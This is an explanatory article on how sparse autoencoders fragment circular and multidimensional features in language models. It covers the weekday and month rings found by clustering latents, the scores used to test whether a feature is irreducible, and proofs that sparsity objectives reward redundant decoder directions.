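# How Sparse Autoencoders Split Circular and Multidimensional Features

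## Sparse autoencoders and features that need more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts. Its input is an activation, the vector of numbers that the larger network holds at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) or, in a vision model, for one patch of an image. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, this vector has 768 numbers. The SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions from a long list. This suits anything the network stores along a single direction. Some language models, however, arrange the days of the week around a circle, and an ordinary SAE tends to spread that circle over many of the directions in its list.

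### Superposition

The individual entries of an activation, its neurons, are poor units of meaning because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. (Here, a feature is something the network represents, not a unit of the autoencoder.) A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. In any larger set, some directions must overlap, so a reading along one also picks up a little of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues call this interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). It does little harm if features are sparse,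 meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When features were not sparse, the networks gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the rest. As features became sparser, the networks represented more of them than they had dimensions.

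### The flat autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing. It has two layers. For an activation x with d entries, the encoder computes a list z of n numbers, and the decoder builds an approximation x̂ from that list:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c are all learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's decoder direction, the fixed vector it scales by its activation and adds to the reconstruction. The full reconstruction is x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, where most of the z's are zero. Because ReLU never outputs a negative number, a latent cannot subtract its direction.

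Training runs over a large stock of activations (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion) and lowers the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ, which the researcher chooses, times a sparsity penalty S that grows as the latents become more active. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with enough latents could copy its input exactly, and we would learn nothing about the input.

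Ideally S would count the active latents, a number known as L0. Minimising that count exactly is computationally intractable, so the usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations themselves. This penalty makes the activations too small. For one latent with activation z, a decoder direction of length one, and a feature whose true strength is t, the loss is (t − z)² + λz. The loss is smallest at z = t − λ/2, so the activation is too low by λ/2 every time the latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the result as a systematic underestimate of how strongly features are present. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, or the penalty needs an equivalent correction. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

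Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, and the autoencoder trains on squared error alone. This lets the researcher set L0 directly and removes the shrinkage. At equal sparsity, their TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, and the margin grew with size. They trained one TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. A latent that never ranks in the top k receives no training signal and goes dead, and dead latents are a common problem in large autoencoders. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and that 7% died in the largest model with countermeasures.

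Under either rule, the penalty or selection treats latents individually, and nothing in the objective groups latents that belong together.

Sparse autoencoders are normally overcomplete, with more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries (sets of decoder directions) of 512 to 131,072 latents. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, a dictionary needs more directions than dimensions to give each feature its own. Many different sums of these directions can then produce the same activation, and sparsity narrows the choice.

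Sparsity does not always produce a meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input (k = 1). Its decoder directions could cover every direction in the space, so some latent would always match the input perfectly, but the dictionary would have no structure. Good reconstruction with few active latents is therefore weak evidence that the latents correspond to the network's own features.

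### Features that need a plane

A multidimensional feature needs two or more dimensions to represent its values and cannot be split into independent or mutually exclusive parts. The standard example is the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in a ring, in calendar order, inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In an idealised version, with the days numbered from Monday as 0, day a sits at the point (cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)). Sunday is then as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, which would be impossible if the seven days were equally spaced along a line.

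The condition about parts excludes two cases that can look like multidimensional features. Latitude and longitude together need two dimensions, but if they vary independently, they are two separate features. A dog's breed might take one dimension per breed, but only one breed is present at a time, so it splits into features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes brings it into either form. A circle fits neither form. Its two coordinates are not independent, because on a unit circle a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0. The days of the week also don't fall onto separate lines, since a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Real activations rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score both kinds of reducibility by degree.

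Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separated two claims that the earlier work on superposition had treated as one: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that representations are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A circular feature contradicts the first claim but can satisfy the second, which Olah considers much deeper. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the origin. Distance along the ray represents intensity, and movement around the circle changes the meaning. A probe for "Tuesday" would still find a direction, but that direction would have no special status among the infinitely many others in the same plane.

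Algebraically, a circle can be described as two one-dimensional features that always occur together, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Olah argues that continuity makes the single-feature description more natural, because a network that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday appears to represent the stretch between the days as well as the days. Engels and colleagues saw this kind of placement in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very late on Monday". The two-feature description also has the problem that any rotation of the cosine and sine axes describes the circle equally well, so nothing in the circle itself makes one pair the true features.

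A feature's manifold is the curved shape on which its values lie, and its subspace is the smallest flat space that contains that shape. The two can have different dimensions. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number, the angle, fixes a position on it, but its subspace is a plane, which has two dimensions. A helix is also one-dimensional, but its subspace has three dimensions. Olah suspects that networks may bend their manifolds through more dimensions than the basic shape requires, to keep neighbouring values distinguishable. Engels and colleagues describe the weekday ring in GPT-2 as closer to a cone than an ideal circle, with an additional axis for intensity that appears as the ring's radius.

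The number of latents an autoencoder needs for a feature depends on the dimension of the subspace containing it, because decoder directions are straight. Two perpendicular directions, east and north, can reach every point of a plane if their coefficients can be positive or negative. Thursday, day 3, lies at about −0.90 east and 0.43 north. A ReLU latent cannot have a negative activation, so the autoencoder needs a separate latent for west, and likewise one for south. That makes four latents, of which at most two are active for any given day. (The strict minimum is three, with directions 120 degrees apart, since every point of the plane lies between two of them.) With one latent for each sign of each axis, a subspace of m dimensions needs 2m latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained toy autoencoders,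 some of which stopped benefiting from additional latents at about that number.

An autoencoder fragments a feature when it uses more latents than the feature's subspace needs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two extremes, capture and tiling. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the feature subspace and represents every value of the feature. In tiling, each latent responds to one region of the manifold, so a circle is split into arcs. The distinction is slightly less clear when activations cannot be negative, because each of the four compass latents is inactive for half of the circle. This still counts as capture because the same four latents are enough for the whole circle. Trained autoencoders often fall between the two extremes, as Bhalla and colleagues found in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

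### A working model of activations

To say that an autoencoder has fragmented a feature, one needs some account of what the features are. The work on this subject mostly shares one, which extends superposition from directions to subspaces:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + noise

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i, a short list of numbers, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ are the axes of that feature's subspace. For the weekday feature, fᵢ would be the two coordinates of a point on the circle, and the columns of Vᵢ would be the two axes of the circle's plane. For a one-dimensional feature, fᵢ is a single number and Vᵢ a single direction, so the older picture is a special case of this one. On any one input, nearly all the fᵢ are zero. The activation at the word "Thursday" in an email might be the sum of a point in the weekday plane, a multiple of a direction for business correspondence, and a few other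 contributions.

The subspaces cannot all be at right angles if their dimensions add up to more than the layer has, so the model assumes only that they are nearly at right angles. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the worst overlap by μ, the largest cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in another. They also cite a classical result that a known search procedure can identify the active subspaces, given all the subspaces and an input without noise, if the number of active features is below ½(1 + 1/μ). With an overlap of 0.05, that allows ten features at once. Michaud and colleagues assume exact right angles to simplify their mathematics, but acknowledge that features in practice violate this assumption.

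The idea that networks represent some features in more than one dimension is a hypothesis. Engels and colleagues, who proposed a version of it, call their evidence preliminary and leave open whether it is the best description of what models do. Bhalla and colleagues adopt their version as a setting in which they can be rigorous, and do not assert that networks satisfy it. The multidimensional hypothesis is also stronger than the one-dimensional one it replaces. Any sum of subspaces can be rewritten as a sum of single directions, so the one-dimensional version can already describe a circle, using one direction for cosine and one for sine. The newer version also requires each term in the sum to be irreducible, which gives the phrase "one feature in several pieces" a definite meaning. Someone who rejects that requirement can interpret the same latents as many small features, each correctly found.

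### Fragmentation and feature splitting

The fragmentation of one continuous feature resembles an older and better-known effect that Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting, in which latents multiply as dictionaries grow. With 512 latents, they found one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a latent for mathematics that splits into latents for algebra and geometry. They don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, because the narrower latents are still easy to identify and may be more useful. They worry more about absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on particular cases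 because a more specific latent includes its direction. For instance, a latent for words that start with S failed to fire on "short", and a latent for that one word fired instead.

When a broad concept splits, the borders between the new latents follow distinctions that exist independently of the autoencoder, such as the difference between algebra and geometry. On a continuous manifold such as a circle, the borders between arcs can fall anywhere, and a second training run may put them somewhere else. The arcs also have an order, each with two neighbours, but no single latent contains any trace of that order. A latent for algebra is narrow but can be understood completely on its own, whereas someone who inspects the latent for one arc can't tell that it is part of a circle.

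In practice the two effects are hard to tell apart. Both produce more latents as the dictionary widens, and both can produce clusters of latents whose decoder directions lie at small angles to one another. The usual test for splitting doesn't distinguish them either. Chanin and colleagues fit a simple classifier for a concept on one latent, then two, then three, and count a split whenever an additional latent markedly improves the result. A classifier for "is a weekday" would improve in the same way if each latent covered one arc of the ring. The terminology adds to the confusion, since Dalili and Mahdavi use "feature splitting" to mean the spreading of one multidimensional feature over many directions. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that their latents might have kept splitting because of manifolds with no unique description in single directions.

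Weekdays are hard to classify because text mostly names seven separate days and seldom the hours between them. Seven latents, one per day, could be a general concept divided into its natural members or a circle cut into seven arcs, and it's impossible to tell which from the list of latents alone. That depends on whether the network uses the arrangement of the days, for example to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

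## Weekdays, months and years recovered by clustering latents

By 2024, researchers had found circles in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, but only hints of them in language models. Engels and colleagues at MIT searched language models for such shapes without choosing the concepts in advance. They expected ordinary flat autoencoders to spread any circle over many latents, so they grouped the latents after training and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for the days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They presented the work at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

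### Why one circle attracts many latents

The method relies on an argument about the sparsity penalty. Suppose an autoencoder has two latents for a circle, one along each axis of its plane. Only a few points on the circle lie on an axis, so almost every point needs both latents, which the penalty discourages. A third latent that points between the first two can represent the nearby points almost by itself, and latents in the other gaps can do the same. Engels and colleagues conclude that a large enough dictionary is likely to learn many directions in the plane instead of two. They consider this explanation plausible but do not prove it.

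They also tried it on synthetic data, with points spread evenly around a circle in two dimensions. An autoencoder with two latents used both on every point. Since activations cannot be negative, it also had to use its constant vector b to shift the reconstructed circle into place. With ten latents, b stayed near zero, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each point. The sparsity loss was about 1.27, down from 1.93 with two latents. Engels and colleagues note that there is no natural choice of directions.

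Latents that crowd around a circle have close neighbours, and the search relies on this closeness.

### From clusters to circles

The first step is to measure the cosine similarity between the latents' decoder directions, which is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. The simplest version of the method then links every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of latents forms a cluster. Two latents on opposite sides of a ring have a negative similarity, but they still end up in the same cluster if a chain of linked latents connects them.

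For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues applied spectral clustering to the latents of an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had trained and released. Spectral clustering treats the latents as a network, with a link of some strength between every pair, and cuts the weak links to divide the network into a chosen number of groups. For Mistral 7B, the researchers trained their own autoencoders on more than a billion tokens, at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32. These autoencoders had too many latents for spectral clustering to be practical, so the researchers linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed links below 0.5, and took the connected sets as clusters. The clusters ranged from two latents to about 1,000.

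| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer searched | 7 | 8 |
| Latents in the autoencoder | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Clear circles | days, months, years | days, months |

The second step rebuilds the activations from one cluster at a time. An activation passes through the whole autoencoder as usual, so every latent keeps its normal activation z. The latents outside the cluster C are then set aside, and the rest give a partial reconstruction:

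x̂(C) = sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents i in C

The method discards tokens on which no latent in the cluster fires. For a weekday cluster, the remaining points come mostly from tokens that name days and exclude most of the activation's other contents.

Each point in this cloud still has as many coordinates as the activation, 768 in GPT-2. The third step is therefore principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular axes and orders them by how much the points vary along them. Engels and colleagues plotted the clouds on pairs of the leading axes and looked for shapes. The first axis usually measured intensity, so the rings for days and months in GPT-2 appeared on the second and third axes. The ring for years appeared on the third and fourth.

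A commenter on Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) applied PCA to the decoder directions of the weekday latents in GPT-2, without running any text through the model. The commenter reported that the days came out in the right order but the ring was much harder to see, and that these latents tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists weekday latents from a spectral clustering experiment on this autoencoder. One responds to weekdays followed by a time of day, and makes words such as "morning" and "afternoon" more likely to come next. Another, according to its automatic label, responds to days of the week, particularly Thursday. A token's position on the ring therefore depends on how strongly several latents fire together, and the decoder directions alone do not contain that information.

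The whole procedure worked on synthetic data with two circles. Engels and colleagues placed the circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each point from one circle or the other, and trained an autoencoder with 64 latents. Nearly all the latents that remained in use lay in one plane or the other. Spectral clustering separated them correctly, and the partial reconstructions matched the original circles almost exactly. This was an easy case because the two circles never occurred together and the space had enough room for both without overlap, whereas a language model adds many features together in one activation.

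In Mistral 7B, the circle of days also has a separate "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday. The circle of months also includes the seasons, with tokens for "winter" between December and January. These placements make sense if the circles represent position in the week or year, but would be odd if the clusters were only collections of similar words.

Engels and colleagues don't say how many latents share each ring. Dalili and Mahdavi later examined the same Mistral autoencoder and selected the latents that fire on at least a fifth of the occurrences of at least one month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. They found 77, though four would be enough to represent a plane. Twelve of the 77 were each the dominant contributor at some point on the ring, but together they supplied only 28% of the selected latents' total activation on month names. Some of the 77 may represent other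 properties of month names, such as their place in a written date, so 77 is an upper estimate of how many latents share this circle.

Dalili and Mahdavi also looked for redundancy across whole dictionaries. They clustered the decoder directions again and divided the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that accounted for 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. These ratios are modest, especially since the 80% threshold tends to lower the dimension count and so raise the ratio. The month ring appears to be much more redundant than the typical cluster.

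### Measuring whether a cluster is irreducible

To test whether a ring is irreducible, Engels and colleagues defined two scores, one for each way a feature can split into parts.

The separability index measures how far a feature is from being two independent parts. For a cloud of points f in a plane, it is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the two coordinates of a point, and the minimum is over all rotations of the axes. I(a; b) is the mutual information between the coordinates, or how much one learns about b from knowing a:

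I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information is zero if the coordinates are independent. A low S means some rotation makes them nearly independent. To estimate the index, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and, for each, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid.

The mixture index tests whether many of the points lie near a single line, as they would if the cloud combined features that occur at different times:

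M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

Here v is a direction and c is a number, which together define the line v·f + c = 0. P is the proportion of points that satisfy the condition, E is an average over all points, and ε is 0.1. The index M is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band around some line, where the band's width depends on how widely the points are scattered. A high M suggests a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a low M as well as a high S. In two synthetic examples, a reducible feature scored S = 0.37 bits and M = 0.64, and an irreducible one scored S = 2.68 bits and M = 0.18.

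The weekday cluster in GPT-2 scored S = 0.95 bits and M = 0.48 in the plane of its ring. That M is high for a circle because the ring consists mostly of seven clumps, with little between them. If the days were equally common and sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through any two corners would already contain 29% of the points. M would be lower for a feature whose values filled the whole circle.

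Engels and colleagues ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by computing both indices in four planes (the first and second principal components, the second and third, and so on) and averaging each index across the planes. A cluster's score was its average S multiplied by one minus its average M. The weekday cluster ranked 9th, the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th, even though averaging lowers the score of a cluster whose ring appears in only one plane.

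The ranking is less reliable further down. When Engels and colleagues instead sorted the clusters by each index separately and used the better of the two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th. Eight clusters that formed no recognised circle also scored higher than the weekdays on the main ranking. The indices can narrow a thousand clusters to a few dozen worth examining, but they can't identify the calendar clusters, because they don't measure what the points mean or whether the days are in order.

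Mendel considers the order the most important part of the finding. Similar words often have similar directions, so it would not be surprising if the weekdays just lay close together. Seven days can be arranged around a ring in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reflections, and only one is the calendar order. For twelve months, there are almost 20 million ways. Someone who looks at several projections of many clusters has more than one chance to find the weekdays in order by luck, but luck is not a realistic explanation for the months.

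### Calendar arithmetic

An ordered ring might still be a by-product of training that the model never uses. To test this, Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every combination of 7 days with 7 intervals and of 12 months with 12 intervals.

| | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
|---|---|---|
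| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing on the calendar problems, even though it has the rings. The other two models could solve them but failed at the same arithmetic in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

Engels and colleagues then altered the activations of Llama and Mistral at the token that names the starting day or month. They fitted a linear probe that maps the leading principal components of these activations to a circle. On a prompt about Monday, for example, they could replace Monday's point on the circle with Friday's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this moved the model's answer towards the one for Friday almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. When they also tried points inside and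 outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

This shows that the plane alone can carry the day to the later layers. The model may also store the day elsewhere, but the experiment could not test this because the averaging removed any copies outside the plane. Engels and colleagues removed them because they might have interfered with the change.

The probe in that experiment came from the calendar prompts, so they repeated the test with the plane found by clustering autoencoder latents in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the effect as the difference between the model's scores for the original answer and the new one, where a more negative number means a stronger effect. The autoencoder plane gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a probe fitted directly to layer 8 activations. When both were applied at layer 6, the autoencoder plane gave −2.32, while the direct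 probe had almost no effect (0.03). Apparently, the autoencoder plane stays much the same from layer to layer, while the direct probe was fitted to details specific to layer 8.

Dalili and Mahdavi also found that moving Mistral's activations around the rings for days and months changes its calendar predictions. So there is good evidence that, for Mistral's weekdays, many separate latents belong to one feature that the model uses as a circle. The evidence is weaker for the GPT-2 rings, because GPT-2 cannot do the task that would test them, and there is no such test for the ring of years.

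### What the search could miss

Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters and found five clear circles, four of which are the days and months in two different models. They give several possible reasons for finding so few. Such features may be rare, or most may need more than two dimensions and have no recognisable shape on a flat plot. The clustering may also have failed to group the latents for some of them, and people may have failed to recognise others.

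People looking for structure by eye are more likely to notice familiar shapes. Mendel argues that researchers who already knew about circles in modular addition were primed to notice more of them, so other kinds of structure may be common but overlooked. A commenter on his post replied that a circle is essentially the only natural way to represent addition that wraps around, so circles should keep appearing whether or not anyone looks for them. These points are compatible, since the circles can be real but still be weak evidence of how common other shapes are.

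One of the paper's authors explained in a comment on Mendel's post that they plotted only the 500 of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters with the highest average similarity between latents. A feature whose latents point in widely different directions would have been more likely to be left out. The numerical ranking covered all 1,000 clusters, but it could not correct for a cluster that was missing some of a feature's latents.

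The method assumes that latents of one feature have similar decoder directions, or at least that a chain of similar directions connects them. Whether this holds for a circle depends on how finely the autoencoder has divided it. If n latents are evenly spaced around a flat ring, neighbours have a similarity of cos(360°/n). This is 0.62 for seven latents, which is above the threshold of 0.5 used for Mistral, but 0.31 for five. Four latents capture a circle neatly, but neighbours are then at right angles and their similarity is zero. This kind of search would therefore tend to miss a circle captured by four latents, but find one that the autoencoder had split more finely. The extra intensity axis in real rings helps somewhat, because it gives all the latents a shared component, which raises their similarity.

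Engels and colleagues varied the clustering threshold for the Mistral weekday cluster. A low threshold merged the cluster into one enormous group, and a high one broke it into single latents. A fairly wide range in between recovered it, and the number of neighbours linked to each latent made little difference. They could check this only because they already knew which cluster they were looking for. Features with more widely spaced latents might need a lower threshold, but the weekday latents would already have merged with others at that threshold.

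Michaud and colleagues looked for the close neighbours that tiling should produce in Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. In layer 12 of the model with 2 billion parameters, latents were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. In some of the autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, which is the spacing expected on a flat ring of about 26 or more evenly spaced latents. This is evidence against very fine tiling on a large scale in that layer. Coarser rings remain possible, since neighbours on a ring of seven or even twelve evenly spaced latents would have similarities well below 0.97. In Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours.

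One can also group latents without requiring them to point in similar directions. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k-subspace clustering, which assigns each decoder direction to whichever of several low-dimensional subspaces it fits best. Four latents spaced 90 degrees apart in one plane would then belong together, even though no two of them are similar. But any two directions lie in a common plane, so a group is informative only if it has clearly more latents than dimensions. The study kept only groups with an estimated dimension of three or more, which would exclude a perfectly flat circle but could include a ring with a third axis for intensity.

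Another option is to group latents that fire on the same tokens. The author who commented on Mendel's post said they had tried this with Jaccard similarity and found no interesting clusters. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Engels and colleagues still suggest combining it with decoder similarity in future work, and decoder similarity fails in at least one test of regrouping. Co-firing also has a weakness on a finely tiled ring, because latents for opposite arcs never fire together and can be linked only through latents for the arcs between them.

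## Why the training objective rewards extra directions

Engels and colleagues gave an informal reason why an autoencoder uses many latents for a circle, which is that one latent pointing between two others can represent what would otherwise take both. Dalili and Mahdavi formalize this and trace the extra latents to two separate causes, a limit on how many latents can be active at once and the L1 penalty, which rewards extra directions even without such a limit. A TopK autoencoder has the limit but no penalty, while a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty has the penalty but no limit, so the two designs may fragment a feature for different reasons.

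### A circle with one active latent

Suppose n decoder directions are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and only one latent can be active for each point. That latent can reach any point on the ray from the centre along its direction. If the target lies at an angle θ from the ray, the nearest reachable point is at a distance of sin θ. This error is largest for targets midway between two directions, where θ = π/n and the error is sin(π/n). The largest error is 0.71 with 4 directions, 0.38 with 8 and 0.13 with 24.

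Once n is fairly large, halving the error takes about twice as many directions, and no finite number removes it. Allowing a second latent to be active removes the error, because the four compass directions can then reproduce every point exactly. Extra directions therefore help in this example only because one latent is active at a time.

### The covering bound

The cost of a missing latent rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature whose subspace has d dimensions (d refers here to the feature and not to the whole activation). They look only at values of one strength t, meaning values at a distance t from the origin, and ask how many decoder directions an autoencoder needs if it may combine at most k of them for any one value. Let N be the smallest number that keeps the error within ε for every value. If k is less than d, then

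N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

The ratio t/ε measures precision, so an error of 10% means t/ε = 10. C is a positive constant that depends on d, on k and on how much of the sphere of radius t the feature's values fill. The difference d − k is the number of dimensions that k latents leave uncovered.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat space of at most k dimensions, and the values within ε of that space form a band on the sphere. The band's share of the sphere is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kN^k ways to choose k or fewer of the N directions, and the resulting bands must together cover the feature's values. So N^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, one active latent covers two small caps at opposite ends of a line. The area of each cap shrinks with the square of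 ε, so N must grow as (t/ε)². Two active latents cover a belt around the sphere, so N only needs to grow as the square root of t/ε.

Each halving of the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2^((d−k)/k). For a 16-dimensional feature, that factor is 32,768 with one active latent, 8 with four and 2 with eight. At k = d the exponent is zero and the bound stops growing, because d perpendicular directions span the whole subspace and can reproduce every value exactly.

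Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative coefficients in this count, whereas the circle example did not. Excluding negative coefficients at most doubles the number of directions, so the exponent stays the same.

Earlier work in signal processing supports this exponent with an upper bound as well as a lower one. In *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018) asked how large a dictionary must be for every vector in a d-dimensional space to have a good approximation from k directions. Both bounds grow as (1/ε)^(d/k−1), apart from factors that do not depend strongly on ε, where ε is the error relative to the vector's length. The exponent d/k − 1 is the same as (d − k)/k. The upper bound applies when k is at most a third of d. The bounds have explicit constants, and for 16 dimensions, four active directions and an error of 10%, the lower bound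 is about 480 directions, compared with 16 when all sixteen can be active.

These large numbers apply only to features with many degrees of freedom. The proof assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. A circle in its own plane meets this condition, since the "sphere" in a plane is a circle, but a curve that winds through a larger subspace does not. Directions placed at regular intervals along such a curve can cover it, and their number grows only in proportion to t/ε, whatever the dimension of the subspace. Weekdays, months and years all lie on curves, so a tight budget should lead to something like the circle example rather than exponential growth.

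The bound also weakens when an activation contains several features. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it to that case by replacing ε with ε + η + μst, where η is the size of the noise, μ is the largest overlap between feature subspaces and s is the number of active features. With an overlap of 0.05 and ten active features, μst is half of t, which keeps the ratio in the bound below 2 and stops the bound from growing indefinitely as ε shrinks.

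They also compared the bound with real data from GPT-2. They took 726 partial reconstructions that a sparse autoencoder produced for tokens about time. Ten dimensions held 90% of the variance in these reconstructions. For each reconstruction, they picked the best single direction out of N time-related decoder directions and scaled it to fit. With d = 10 and k = 1, the theory implies that halving the worst error takes at least about 512 times as many directions. The measured error fell slowly as N increased, but this is fairly weak support because they fitted the height of the theoretical line to the data, and because the worst error depends on a single badly matched token.

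### How the L1 penalty favours a third direction

An L1 autoencoder can activate as many latents as it likes, so it could represent every circle with two axes (or four latents, with one for each sign). Dalili and Mahdavi show why this is not the cheapest solution. They use the loss

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

With half the squared error in place of the full one, the penalty lowers a single latent's activation by λ instead of λ/2.

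The point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1 has two coordinates of 0.707. If λ = 0.1 and the decoder directions lie along the axes, the best activations are 0.607 each, and the reconstruction falls short by 0.1 along both axes. The error term is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.010 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.214 = 0.121, for a total of 0.131. Adding a decoder direction at 45 degrees, with λ unchanged, lets a single latent represent the point with an activation of 0.9. The error term is then 0.005 and the penalty is 0.090, for a total of 0.095.

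Most of the saving comes from the penalty, which is proportional to the total distance travelled along the decoder directions, because two sides of a square are longer than its diagonal. A point on one of the axes already has a loss of 0.095, so the two axes are ideal for the four points where they cross the circle and worse for every other point. The same calculation gives a loss of λ/cos(π/n) − λ²/(2cos²(π/n)) for the worst-placed point between n evenly spaced directions.

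| Evenly spaced directions | Worst error with one active latent | Highest loss on the circle with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.131 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.102 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.096 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.095 |

Adding directions beyond 24 barely lowers the L1 loss, although the error with one active latent is still considerable at 24. An L1 autoencoder can always activate two neighbouring latents for a point between them, and when the neighbours are close together, this adds very little to the loss.

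### The general result

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that other choices of the third direction in this example would also lower the average loss. Suppose the decoder has d perpendicular directions of length one that span the feature subspace, and the feature's values are spread uniformly over the sphere of radius t. If λ is less than t/√d, adding any direction inside the subspace lowers the average loss, unless it repeats or reverses one of the original d.

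The argument compares what a new latent costs with what it saves. For a value whose coordinates are all larger than λ in size, the best code on the axes falls short by λ in each coordinate. Giving the new latent a small activation a adds λa to the penalty. It also reduces the error by about a times the length of the shortfall measured along the new direction. If that direction has coordinates c₁, …, c_d, and the value's coordinates have matching signs, this length is

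λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|)

The sum in brackets is 1 for an axis and greater than 1 for every other direction of length one. The new latent therefore reduces the loss on these values. On all other values its activation can stay at zero, leaving the loss unchanged, so the average loss must fall.

If S is the sum in brackets and P is the probability of drawing a value with the required coordinates, the average loss falls by at least

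(λ²/2)(S − 1)² P

This guarantee is very conservative. For the point at 45 degrees, the guaranteed reduction in loss is about 0.0009, while the actual reduction was 0.036. The gap arises because the proof keeps the activations of the two axis latents fixed, but most of the actual reduction comes from switching them off.

Adding a latent to a dictionary can never raise its minimum loss, so it may not seem surprising that an extra latent helps. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore also prove a version in which the number of latents stays fixed. They start from a dictionary that contains the axes and some spare latents, each a copy of an axis. Turning one copy even slightly towards the diagonal lowers the average loss, so a dictionary with the correct axes and spare copies is not even a local minimum. This setting has only one feature, so a spare latent has nothing else to represent. In a language model,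 using the spare latent for another feature might lower the loss more.

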